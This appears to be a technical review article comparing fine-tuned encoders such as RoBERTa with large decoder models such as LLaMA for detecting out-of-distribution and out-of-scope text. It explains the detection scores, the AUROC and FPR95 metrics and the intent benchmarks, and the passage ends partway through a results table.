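# Large Generative Language Models versus Fine-Tuned Encoders at Detecting Out-of-Distribution Text

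## Near and far shifts, the benchmarks and the detection scores

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of identifying inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier was trained on. Suppose a bank's chat assistant handles only money transfers, and a customer asks, "what is in my account?" A plain classifier must assign one of its existing labels, so it treats the message as a transfer request and the customer gets a transfer form. With a detector, the assistant can reject the message by declining it, asking the customer to rephrase, or passing the conversation to a person.

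Text that belongs to one of the classes a system handles is called in-distribution (ID), and text that belongs to none of them is called out-of-distribution (OOD). In work on dialogue systems, a class is called an intent, meaning what the user wants, and an OOD text is called an out-of-scope (OOS) query. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, call such queries inevitable, since few users know exactly what a system supports. They also point out that wrongly accepting a query is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because the user gets a completely wrong answer instead of a request to try again.

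For some years the usual detector was a fine-tuned encoder such as BERT, with a few hundred million parameters at most. Researchers have since tried language models with billions of parameters instead, and they disagree about how much the extra size helps, partly because their tests differ. Two papers can both report results on "near" shifts in the same dataset but use different texts, or both report an error rate at 95% but count different errors.

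### Near and far shifts

A far shift is OOD text from a different domain or dataset, such as a film review sent to a classifier of newsgroup posts. A near shift is OOD text from the same domain but an unseen class, such as the balance query above. Near shifts are usually harder to detect because the text shares its vocabulary and tone with the ID data, and only the request is new.

*Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2021) counts a text as OOD only when its true class is missing from the training labels. It excludes texts that differ from the training data only in domain, because they still fit the classes the model has learned. For example, a classifier trained to label one set of film reviews as positive or negative can still label reviews from another site.

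The word "near" has two uses in the literature. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023), which tests frozen models of up to 65 billion parameters, creates near shifts by holding out classes. It takes a single domain of CLINC150, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, and treats half of its intents as ID and the other half as OOD. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives much the same definition, a change of class without a change of domain, but for CLINC150 it uses the dataset's own out-of-scope queries as OOD and all 150 intents as ID.

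The out-of-scope queries that Larson and colleagues collected can be near or far, depending on which in-scope queries they are compared with. Larson and colleagues describe them as similar in style to their in-scope queries and often similar in topic. Examples include "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom". Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, checked 100 of them, found four about banking and none about credit cards, and therefore classify them as "out-of-domain". Both views are defensible, because an assistant with 150 intents has one for sending texts, which is fairly close to creating a contact, while an assistant that only does banking has nothing similar.

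In that 2021 study, RoBERTa (an encoder of the BERT family) learned a set of banking intents from five examples each. It then rejected 97.0% of CLINC150's own out-of-scope queries but only 78.4% of queries from held-out banking intents, with in-scope accuracy at 83.8% in both tests. A good score on the first kind of test is therefore weak evidence of a good score on the second. The queries from held-out intents fit the definition of a near shift, and the others are better called CLINC150's out-of-scope queries.

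Holding out a class does not guarantee a near shift either. SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant commands, has seven intents, ranging from restaurant bookings to music. Zhang et al. (2025) hold out the weather and restaurant intents and classify the result as a near shift. The remaining intents cover music, books and film listings, and most people would say that a question about tomorrow's rain comes from a different domain.

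### Encoders, decoder-only models and the sentence vector

Both kinds of model are transformers, networks in which each token (a word or a piece of one) draws information from other tokens. An encoder reads the whole text in both directions and learns to fill in masked words. A decoder-only model such as GPT or LLaMA reads from left to right and learns to predict the next token. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes encoders as the usual choice for understanding tasks such as classification, and decoder-only models for writing. Detection therefore seems to suit encoders, but most of the recent growth in size has been in decoder-only models. BERT-large has 340 million parameters, while the LLaMA models in the 2023 study have between 7 and 65 billion, roughly 20 to 190 times as many.

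Both kinds of model produce one vector per token, but most detectors need one vector per text, called the embedding. With an encoder, the embedding is usually the vector of a special first token, which can include information from all the tokens after it. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, do this with RoBERTa. In a decoder-only model, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so Liu and colleagues use the last token's vector, the only one that can reflect the whole text. A third option is to average the vectors of all the tokens. Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, found that the average worked slightly better than the first token's vector for classifying intents with an unmodified BERT.

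There are three ways to use a large model for detection. The simplest is to freeze it, embed the known texts and the new text, and measure how far the new text's embedding is from those of the known texts.

Fine-tuning uses ID data to change the model's weights or to train a small set of added ones. Discriminative fine-tuning adds a classification layer to the model and trains it on the labels. Generative fine-tuning trains the model to produce the class name or the ID text itself, token by token. The 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues uses generative fine-tuning, then compares the probabilities that the tuned and untuned models assign to a text.

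The last way is to prompt the model with a list of intents or some examples, and have it name the intent of a new query or say that none fits. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) shows a short prompt for a banking dataset, with three labelled queries and a fourth whose label is left blank. If the intents have no written definitions, someone has to supply them. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to write a definition for each intent from its name and training examples. A prompted model normally returns only a label or an answer that none fits, so there is no score to compare with a threshold.

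### Five detection scores

The other two uses produce a detection score $S(x)$ for each text $x$, and the system accepts the text if the score reaches a threshold. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more ID-like text. The first two scores use the logits, the raw numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ that a classifier gives to its $K$ classes. The other three use the embedding $h(x)$.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the confidence of the classifier in its favourite class:

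$$S(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The idea is that a classifier facing something strange will spread its bets. Often it does not, and strange inputs get high confidence too.

The energy score keeps only the denominator of that fraction:

$$S(x) = \log \sum_{k} e^{f_k(x)}$$

The energy score measures the total evidence for all known classes, however that evidence is divided among them. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but raises the energy score by 5, so MSP loses information that the energy score keeps. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), which proposed the score for image classifiers, compares two pictures as an example. The in-distribution picture and the out-of-distribution one got softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, too close to tell them apart, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

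A decoder-only model has no classification layer and outputs a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The 2023 study of LLaMA models therefore uses the logit for the first token of each class name as that class's logit, and renames any class whose first token is the same as another's.

The Mahalanobis distance needs the mean embedding $\mu_k$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how much the ID embeddings vary in each direction:

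$$S(x) = -\min_k \, (h(x)-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_k)$$

This is the squared distance to the centre of the nearest class, with less weight on directions in which known texts vary a lot. Say the embeddings have variance 4 along one axis and 1 along another. A text two units from the centre has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1 if it lies along the first axis and 4/1 = 4 if it lies along the second. Estimating $\Sigma$ requires enough examples. With a single example per class, every example equals its own class mean, so the estimated variance is zero. The 2023 LLaMA study tested that case, and the score did no better than chance.

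Two of the papers print the formula with the wrong sign for their own decision rules. Zhou and colleagues include an extra minus sign, given their rule that higher scores mean OOD, and Uppaal and colleagues omit the minus sign that their accept rule needs. The formula above comes from Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, with the sign reversed so that higher scores mean ID.

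Cosine distance compares the new text with stored ID texts $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and keeps the best match:

$$S(x) = \max_i \cos\big(h(x), h(x_i)\big)$$

The cosine distance score measures how close a text's vector is in direction to the nearest vector from a known text, ignoring the vectors' lengths. It needs no class labels and can work from very few examples.

The k-nearest-neighbour distance first scales every embedding to length one, giving $z(x)$, and then measures the distance to the $k$-th closest stored text, $z_{(k)}$:

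$$S(x) = -\lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

This score measures the distance from the new text to its $k$-th nearest known text. For $k=1$ it ranks texts exactly as cosine does, since the squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine. A larger $k$ protects against one odd or mislabelled text in the store.

### AUROC and FPR95 by hand

Suppose the transfer assistant scores ten queries by cosine similarity. All the numbers are invented.

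| Score | Query | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Send 50 to my sister | ID |
| 0.90 | Transfer the rent to my landlord | ID |
| 0.88 | Did my transfer to Anna arrive? | OOD |
| 0.85 | Move 200 into savings | ID |
| 0.80 | Pay Tom back for lunch | ID |
| 0.60 | The usual to the other pot please | ID |
| 0.55 | What is in my account? | OOD |
| 0.40 | Raise my card limit | OOD |
| 0.30 | Is the branch open on Sunday? | OOD |
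| 0.20 | Any good films on tonight? | OOD |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ID text scores higher than a random OOD text. Five ID queries and five OOD queries make 25 pairs. The question about Anna scores lower than two of the ID queries and higher than three, and the other four OOD queries score lower than all five. So 2 + 20 = 22 pairs are in the right order, and AUROC is 22/25 = 0.88. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

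FPR95 is the share of OOD texts wrongly accepted as ID when the threshold is set to accept at least 95% of ID texts. With five ID texts, that means accepting all five, which puts the threshold at 0.60. One in five OOD queries is then accepted, so FPR95 is 20%. Some papers call this FAR@95.

On a small test set, a single bad case can change FPR95 much more than AUROC. If the vague sixth query had scored 0.10, AUROC would fall to 18/25 = 0.72, but FPR95 would jump from 20% to 100%, because a threshold low enough to admit that query would admit every other query too.

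A deployed assistant has to choose one threshold, its operating point. At 0.70 it rejects five queries, four of them correctly. Its OOS recall (the share of OOS queries that it rejects) and its precision (the share of its rejections that are correct) are both 4/5, so OOS F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is also 4/5. Studies of prompted models mostly have to report measures of this kind.

FPR95 depends on which class counts as positive. The 20% above was calculated with ID as the positive class, the convention also used by Uppaal and colleagues and the 2023 LLaMA study. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (Gangal, Arora and colleagues, 2019) treats OOD as positive. Under that convention, the threshold must catch 95% of OOD texts, which here means all five, so it has to be above 0.88. Three of the five genuine transfer requests are then rejected,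 and FPR95 is 60%, even though the scores are the same and AUROC is still 0.88. The paper's written definition, taken literally, is the share of rejected texts that are really ID, which is 3 out of 8, or 37.5%.

Podolskiy and colleagues noticed the problem and report both versions. For an LSTM, an older type of network, scored with MSP on CLINC150, the error is 31.2% with OOD as positive and 50.7% with ID as positive. For RoBERTa with MSP on SNIPS, the error is instead higher with OOD as positive (25.5%) than with ID as positive (18.2%), so no simple correction converts between the two conventions. AUROC is safer for comparing results across papers.

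### The benchmarks

Eight datasets do most of the work in this literature.

| Dataset | Texts | Classes | OOD text included |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | Crowd-written requests to an assistant | 150 intents in 10 domains | 1,200 queries, 1,000 of them for testing |
| BANKING77 | 13,083 customer queries to a bank | 77 intents | None |
| HINT3 | Messages to three live chatbots | 21, 28 and 59 intents | 166, 539 and 708 test queries |
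| ROSTD | Commands to an assistant | 12 intents, or 3 when merged | About 4,590 sentences |
| SNIPS | About 14,500 voice-assistant commands | 7 intents | None |
| 20 Newsgroups | Posts to internet discussion groups | 20 topics | None |
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews | Positive, negative | None |
| NewsCategory | News items | News categories | None |

The last three serve mainly for far shifts. Researchers often train a model on 20 Newsgroups and use texts from the others as out-of-distribution inputs. Uppaal and colleagues pair 20 Newsgroups with seven out-of-distribution datasets, including SST-2, NewsCategory and CLINC150. They also split NewsCategory into two disjoint groups of categories to create a same-domain test.

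These far pairs have a weakness, which Zhang and colleagues found in 2025. They used the plain probability that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model assigns to a text as a detection score, with 20 Newsgroups as ID and SST-2 as OOD. The AUROC was 0.008, which is far worse than chance, but flipping the sign of the score would give 0.992. They attribute this to length, because newsgroup posts are much longer than single review sentences and language models give short texts higher probability regardless of content. A detector can therefore come close to solving this benchmark without using the meaning of the texts, so a near-perfect far-shift result is less impressive than people tend to think.

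Larson and colleagues collected CLINC150's out-of-scope queries from crowd workers' failed attempts to write for one of the 150 intents and from new prompts on other topics. Only about 69% of the queries from the new prompts were out of scope, and the team had to remove the rest but missed some. Podolskiy and colleagues found a request for today's weather forecast labelled out-of-scope, although the dataset has a weather intent, and they attribute their detector's top errors on CLINC150 to mislabelled queries. Once detectors reach an AUROC of 0.98 on this dataset, further gains may have more to do with the labels than with the model.

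BANKING77 has 77 intents in one domain, and some partly overlap, such as failed top-ups and reverted top-ups. This makes it well suited to testing near shifts, but researchers have to create the OOS queries themselves. Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this by treating 27 randomly chosen intents as out of scope. For CLINC150's banking domain, they deliberately held out intents that are easily confused with in-scope ones, keeping "bill balance" in scope and putting "balance" out.

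The choice of which intents to hold out as OOD affects results, and SNIPS is the clearest case. The dataset, introduced in *Snips Voice Platform* (2018), was not designed to include OOD queries, so each later team makes its own split. Podolskiy and colleagues average over random splits and report that results drop sharply when one of two similar intents, searching for a film screening and searching for a creative work, is in scope and the other is not. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023) puts both out of scope, while the 2025 likelihood paper holds out the weather and restaurant intents.

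ROSTD uses newly written out-of-distribution sentences instead of held-out classes. Gangal and colleagues showed annotators examples of every intent and asked for sensible, grammatical sentences that fit none of them, and two other annotators then checked each one. Many of the sentences are vague or subjective questions, such as which colour goes well with navy blue. Encoders detect ROSTD's out-of-distribution sentences easily, and RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis distance reaches an AUROC of 0.998.

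HINT3 is the closest to real use. Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020), in *HINT3*, collected the first messages that customers sent over 15 days to chatbots for a mattress shop, a fitness-supplement shop and a gaming site. Many of the out-of-scope messages are near shifts in the full sense, such as a question about mattress delivery during a lockdown. The annotators also marked every message in a non-Latin script or a mix of languages as out of scope. They agreed on only 73% to 80% of messages, and the team attributes much of this to intents with unclear borders. If people who know the business disagree this often, no detector should be expected to get near 100% on this dataset.

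## The view that small encoders are enough

The case for small encoders has two parts. A frozen encoder already catches almost all far shifts, so a model fifty times larger has few errors left to remove. Near shifts are harder for a frozen encoder, but an encoder can learn to detect them from labelled in-distribution data. There is good evidence for both, but they are hard to combine because the training that helps with near shifts worsens the detection of far ones.

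### Far shifts without any training

Uppaal and colleagues kept the weights of RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million parameters, unchanged and scored texts by Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance. For comparison, they fine-tuned three copies for ten epochs (full passes through the training data). They trained the first with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. For the second, they added a contrastive loss, which pulls texts of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. They gave the third extra masked-word training on the in-distribution texts before training it to classify.

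With 20 Newsgroups as ID and RTE (pairs of short texts for testing whether one statement follows from another) as OOD, the frozen model's FPR95 was 0%. The best fine-tuned copy had an FPR95 of 24.8%, so it accepted about a quarter of the RTE texts as newsgroup posts. The frozen model also scored 0% on five of the other six OOD datasets. On the sixth, a set of film reviews called IMDB, it scored 1.2% with the Mahalanobis distance. IMDB is the only one of the seven with long texts, which fits the 2025 finding that length alone nearly separates newsgroup posts from short sentences. Some of the 0% results are probably due to the benchmark being easy.

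Uppaal and colleagues attribute the frozen model's success to domain clusters. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa places all the newsgroup posts in one narrow region of its embedding space. The centres of the twenty topics are only 1.5 degrees apart on average, while a typical post is 4.3 degrees from the centre of its own topic. The topics therefore overlap almost completely, and classification accuracy is 5%, the same as random guessing. Texts from another dataset land in a different region, so a distance score detects them easily.

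Fine-tuning breaks up this cluster because the loss only rewards telling the topics apart. After one epoch, it has split into twenty clusters, one per topic, whose centres are about 90 degrees apart. Nothing in the loss keeps out-of-distribution texts away from these clusters, so an RTE text ends up between the topics it most resembles, much closer to the newsgroup posts than it was before fine-tuning.

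### What a larger frozen model adds

In their study of LLaMA models, Liu and colleagues used RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) as the encoder in the frozen comparison. FPR95 is in brackets.

| ID dataset | Frozen model | Mahalanobis AUROC | Cosine AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | RoBERTa-large | 0.998 (0.2%) | 0.998 (0.2%) |
| 20 Newsgroups | LLaMA-7B | 0.997 (0%) | 0.998 (0%) |
| 20 Newsgroups | LLaMA-65B | 1.000 (0%) | 0.999 (0%) |
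| SST-2 | RoBERTa-large | 0.971 (15.2%) | 0.919 (41.4%) |
| SST-2 | LLaMA-7B | 0.991 (0%) | 0.990 (0.6%) |
| SST-2 | LLaMA-65B | 0.991 (0.7%) | 0.990 (0.7%) |

LLaMA-7B and the small encoders tie on 20 Newsgroups, but LLaMA-7B is clearly better on SST-2, with a larger gap in FPR95 than one would expect from the AUROC figures. SST-2 is probably the more informative test because its ID texts are single sentences and several of its OOD datasets also consist of short texts, such as questions and image captions, so length is less useful for telling them apart. The case for small encoders is therefore weaker on SST-2 than on 20 Newsgroups. There is a stronger case against scaling beyond LLaMA-7B, since going from 7 to 65 billion parameters made no real difference on either dataset.

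LLaMA-7B's lead also depends on its numerical precision. When Liu and colleagues stored its weights as 8-bit integers, a common way to reduce a large model's memory use, its Mahalanobis AUROC on SST-2 fell to 0.955, below that of RoBERTa-large at full precision. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers barely changed the AUROC (0.990). The choice of score matters even more. With 20 Newsgroups as ID, frozen LLaMA-7B had an AUROC of 0.441 with MSP and 0.571 with the energy score. Both scores use the logits of the class names, and a model that hasn't been trained on the task is unlikely to produce those names.

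Frozen encoders fail on some shifts between datasets. In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested pairs of datasets with the same classes but different sources. Frozen RoBERTa-base with the Mahalanobis distance separated SST-2 from IMDB almost perfectly in both directions. On two datasets for detecting toxic comments, Twitter and Jigsaw, it accepted 44% of the Jigsaw texts when Twitter was ID and 74% of the Twitter texts when Jigsaw was ID. These texts are not OOD by Zhou and colleagues' definition, but anyone who wants to reject them can't rely on a frozen RoBERTa.

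### Near shifts with labelled data

Domain clusters also explain why frozen encoders do badly on near shifts. If the unseen classes come from the same source as the known ones, their texts fall into the same cluster. Uppaal and colleagues tested this on NewsCategory, which they split so that similar topics, such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture", were either both known or both unseen. The frozen model's AUROC was 0.816 with the nearest-neighbour distance and 0.550 with the Mahalanobis distance, which is barely better than chance.

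Contrastive fine-tuning raised these to 0.925 and 0.877, and cross-entropy fine-tuning raised them to 0.924 and 0.887, according to the epoch-by-epoch results. (The main results table gives the contrastive figures for both models, apparently by mistake.) After one epoch of cross-entropy training, the nearest-neighbour AUROC was already 0.927, and nine more epochs did not change it much.

The strongest encoder results come from Podolskiy and colleagues, who fine-tuned RoBERTa on the in-distribution intents and applied the Mahalanobis distance. Averaged over ten runs, this gave an AUROC of 0.984 on CLINC150, 0.998 on ROSTD and 0.976 on SNIPS. The same model with maximum softmax probability (MSP) got 0.971, 0.993 and 0.953, and a likelihood ratio between two small language models got 0.914 on CLINC150.

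Their explanation starts from the shape of the embedding space after fine-tuning. The centres of the 150 CLINC150 intents are almost exactly at right angles to each other, they are all about the same distance from the origin, and each query sits close to the centre of its intent. The ID queries therefore vary along roughly 150 directions and hardly at all along the remaining hundreds. One can rewrite the Mahalanobis distance in terms of these directions:

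$$d(x) = \min_k \sum_i \frac{y_{i,k}(x)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $y_{i,k}(x)$ is how far the text lies from the centre of class $k$ along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the ID texts in that direction. OOD queries deviate in directions where ID queries barely vary, and the small variance there makes even a small deviation count as a large distance. Euclidean distance doesn't weight directions by their variance, and it did far worse. Podolskiy and colleagues saw this pattern of deviation only in the fine-tuned RoBERTa, not in the frozen RoBERTa or in a convolutional network trained on the same intents.

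It is less clear how well these results apply to near shifts. CLINC150's own out-of-scope queries and ROSTD's newly written sentences are both easier to detect than held-out classes. That leaves SNIPS, where the FPR95 was 11.2%, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points across runs and splits. Some errors were mislabelled queries, but others were the kind that near shifts produce. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector accepted "read my friend's text message".

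Chen and colleagues found the same difference between datasets. After fine-tuning, RoBERTa-base with the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 1.1% on ROSTD and 12.3% on CLINC150, but 58.2% on held-out topics in NewsCategory and 64.1% on those in AGNews, another news dataset. The frozen model did worse on all four (31.3%, 73.3%, 90.1% and 87.6%), so labels helped in every case. But the fine-tuned detector still accepted more than half of the texts on unseen news topics, so near shifts remain unsolved.

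Among encoders, size seems to matter little. In Chen and colleagues' tests, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large was no better than RoBERTa-base on unseen classes (34.6% against 33.9% average FPR95), and the frozen large model was clearly worse than the frozen base one. Podolskiy and colleagues, however, found that larger encoders beat smaller ones on CLINC150, and by less on ROSTD. They also found that distilled encoders, small models trained to imitate larger ones, lost almost no performance when combined with the Mahalanobis distance.

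### The cost of fine-tuning, and early stopping

The obvious objection is that a deployed system encounters both kinds of shift, and fine-tuning improves detection of one while worsening detection of the other. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered the average FPR95 from 70.7% to 33.9% on unseen classes, but raised it from 29.9% to 81.0% on the pairs with the same classes and different sources.

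They attribute the damage to the loss of general linguistic information. While fine-tuning RoBERTa on SST-2, they regularly checked how well a simple classifier could use its embeddings to predict sentence length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Neither property matters for sentiment. As training went on, sentiment accuracy rose, but accuracy on both properties fell, as did the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews as OOD. SST-2 sentences average 19 tokens and IMDB reviews 230, so losing length information removes the easiest way to tell them apart.

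Uppaal and colleagues propose early stopping, which means ending training before the damage builds up. Their epoch-by-epoch results for cross-entropy fine-tuning, using the Mahalanobis distance, show how well this works.

| ID and OOD data | Epoch | Classification accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | Frozen | 5.3% | 1.000 | 0% |
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | 1 | 79.1% | 0.961 | 22.1% |
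| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | 4 | 85.1% | 0.958 | 23.8% |
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | 10 | 85.8% | 0.945 | 28.5% |
| IMDB, SST-2 | Frozen | 50.0% | 0.996 | 0.4% |
| IMDB, SST-2 | 1 | 93.8% | 0.951 | 25.4% |
| IMDB, SST-2 | 10 | 93.9% | 0.893 | 61.8% |

With IMDB as ID, stopping after one epoch is an easy choice because the other nine add almost nothing to accuracy and more than double the FPR95. With 20 Newsgroups, stopping after four epochs lowers accuracy by less than one point. But most of the fall in AUROC on 20 Newsgroups, and a large part of it on IMDB, happens during the first epoch. Early stopping prevents further damage but can't restore the frozen model's 0% FPR95. It is also hard to know when to stop without OOD examples, since ID accuracy keeps rising or stays flat while detection gets worse.

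Training methods that change the encoder less don't fix the problem either. Uppaal and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the classification layer. This preserved the domain cluster, but accuracy on 20 Newsgroups was only 61% after 100 epochs, compared with 86% with full fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues tried three methods for keeping fine-tuned weights close to the original ones. The best method trains the classification layer first and then the whole model. It cut the FPR95 on changes of source from 81.0% to 60.3%, still twice the frozen model's figure, but raised it on unseen classes from 33.9% to 41.6%.

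A better reply is to keep both models. Chen and colleagues' score, GNOME, takes the Mahalanobis distance of a text in the frozen encoder and in the fine-tuned one, puts the two on a common scale and averages them:

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d_{\text{frozen}}(x)-m_{\text{frozen}}}{s_{\text{frozen}}} + \frac{d_{\text{tuned}}(x)-m_{\text{tuned}}}{s_{\text{tuned}}}\right)$$

The means $m$ and standard deviations $s$ come from the distances of held-back ID texts. GNOME had an average FPR95 of 36.9% on changes of source and 36.1% on unseen classes. In each case it was slightly worse than the better single model and far better than the worse one. An ensemble of five fine-tuned encoders still had an FPR95 of 80.6% on changes of source, so the improvement does not come from running several models alone. GNOME's two encoders together have about 250 million parameters, less than 4% of a 7-billion-parameter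 model, so using both still fits the view that small encoders are enough.

### Recent small encoders on BANKING77

The most impressive near-shift results for small encoders are on BANKING77, from 2025 and 2026. Researchers keep 25%, 50% or 75% of the 77 intents as known, treat the rest as OOS, and report OOS F1. A useful baseline for this metric is a system that rejects every query. When only a quarter of the intents are known, about three quarters of the test queries are OOS, so this baseline has a precision of about 0.75, a recall of 1 and an OOS F1 of about 86%.

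| Detector | 25% known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every query | 86 | 67 | 40 |
| Fine-tuned BERT with MSP | 39.4 | 46.3 | 46.1 |
| Fine-tuned BERT with ADB | 85.1 | 79.4 | 67.3 |
| Frozen MiniLM with cluster boundaries | 94.0 | 88.2 | 86.5 |
| DROID | 96.6 | 94.4 | 91.2 |

ADB (adaptive decision boundary) learns a boundary around the centre of each intent and rejects any input that falls outside all of them. With 25% of the intents known, it does no better than rejecting everything. The results with 75% known are therefore more informative, and there both recent methods are far ahead of the baseline.

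In *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*, Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) use MiniLM, a frozen sentence encoder with 22 million parameters, less than a fifth as many as RoBERTa-base. They split the training queries of each intent into two clusters and give each cluster a radius equal to the average distance of its queries from the centre plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The method accepts a new query as in-scope if it falls inside any cluster's radius. When they replaced MiniLM with SmolLM, a decoder-only model with 135 million parameters, out-of-scope F1 with 75% of intents known fell from 86.5 to 55.4. This is weak evidence about decoders with billions of parameters, but it shows that using a model with six times the parameters need not help.

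However, with 75% of intents known, the method did worse than ADB on the known intents, with an average F1 of 70.3 against 86.4. Its overall accuracy was 77.8%, against 81.4% for ADB. Xu and colleagues also set the width of the boundaries using some OOS queries, which a new deployment may not have.

*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) combines two frozen sentence encoders and trains only a small network of 1.56 million parameters on top. One encoder is general-purpose. The other is a RoBERTa adapted to dialogue by training it to reconstruct unlabelled CLINC150 queries from damaged versions. The network's training data also includes questions from a reading-comprehension dataset and artificial OOS examples made by mixing the embeddings of two different intents. With half of the intents known, OOS F1 was 92.9 with the adapted encoder but only 78.8 with an ordinary one.

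The DROID scores are less comparable than they look in the table, because the test set always includes 1,200 of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries, even when the intents come from BANKING77. With 75% of intents known, these make up about 60% of the OOS queries, and few of them have anything to do with banking, so the hardest setting for near shifts mostly tests easier shifts. Rejecting every query would score about 63 on this test set, compared with 40 without the CLINC150 queries. ADB's scores are also identical to two decimals in both papers even though the test sets differ, so the gaps between rows are only a rough guide. MiniLM's result is the better evidence, since its OOS queries on BANKING77 all come from held-out banking intents.

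Two other recent papers differ on whether larger models help. In *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (2025), a BERT-based detector got worse when Llama 3, a much larger model, replaced BERT. Yang, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP*, trained BERT-base and the decoder-only GPT-2 to sort scientific papers into 176 subject areas. They found that a detection method borrowed from computer vision gave no significant gain over MSP, and concluded that the task needs larger models.

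The encoders in these tests are all fairly old designs. The tests don't include ModernBERT, a redesigned encoder from late 2024, so it is unclear how much a newer small encoder would improve near-shift detection.

Small encoders also need labels, which is probably the most serious limit on the view. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) compares prompted large models with fine-tuned classifiers. On ATIS, a dataset of flight enquiries with plenty of labelled examples and a stable set of intents, the fine-tuned classifier was significantly more accurate and much cheaper. The large model did better where labels were scarce, where the intents kept changing, or where rejecting out-of-scope queries mattered. DROID partly addresses the scarcity problem. In a separate test of its encoders, using only a fifth of the BANKING77 labels, roughly 23 queries per intent, lowered OOS F1 with 75% of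 intents known only from 90.5 to 87.6. An assistant whose intents change every week may have fewer than 23 labelled queries per intent.

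## The view that scale improves near-shift detection: frozen embeddings

Frozen encoders do badly on near shifts. On held-out news topics, a frozen RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance, and only improved after training on labelled texts. The rival view is that a large enough model doesn't need this training, because it has already learned to tell closely related requests apart by predicting text. If so, someone building an assistant could skip fine-tuning, store a few example queries for each intent, and start rejecting unfamiliar queries right away.

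The evidence comes from two kinds of test. Liu and colleagues compared four sizes of LLaMA on held-out intents but did not include a frozen encoder. Several benchmarks compare large models with BERT on held-out topics but give the detector no class labels.

### Turning a frozen decoder into a detector

Liu and colleagues run each known text through LLaMA and keep the vector at the last token. For "what is in my account?", this is the vector at the question mark, which has 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter model. Pretraining shaped this vector to predict the next token, which doesn't guarantee that it also summarises the sentence. But predicting what follows a question requires a good deal of information about its meaning.

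The detector uses these vectors to compute the class means and the shared covariance matrix for the Mahalanobis distance, without changing the model's weights. It then rejects a new query if the query's last-token vector lies too far from every class mean.

CLINC150 has 150 queries per intent, so the eight or so known intents in one domain supply at most 1,200 texts. A covariance matrix estimated from 1,200 vectors with 4,096 dimensions has no inverse, and the Mahalanobis formula needs one. The matrix therefore has to be modified, and the scores depend on how this is done. Xu and colleagues, for example, keep only the variance of each dimension in their MiniLM detector and add a small constant to it. Larger models make the problem worse because their vectors are longer and the number of texts stays the same. Cosine distance avoids the problem because it doesn't require a covariance estimate.

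MSP and the energy score work much less well on a frozen decoder because they rely on class names, which the decoder is unlikely to produce. After "send 50 to my sister", a frozen LLaMA is far more likely to continue with a full stop or a new sentence than with the word "transfer". The logits for "transfer" and "balance" are mostly by-products of predicting something else. MSP compares these few logits only with one another, so an accidental gap between two unlikely words can be mistaken for confidence. The energy score combines them, so it roughly measures how likely any of the class names is to come next.

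On near shifts, MSP and the energy score are still better than chance. With LLaMA-7B, MSP had an AUROC of 0.720 on banking queries and 0.584 on travel queries, and the energy score had 0.722 and 0.637. This is probably because a question about a transfer makes banking words a little more likely. Size helps here too, but LLaMA-65B's scores of 0.823 and 0.826 on banking are still below LLaMA-7B's AUROC with either distance score.

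### Four sizes of LLaMA on held-out intents

For the near-shift test, Liu and colleagues held out half of the intents in each of CLINC150's banking and travel domains. The table gives their AUROC for the frozen models, averaged over five random seeds, with FPR95 in brackets.

| Frozen model | Banking, cosine | Banking, Mahalanobis | Travel, cosine | Travel, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
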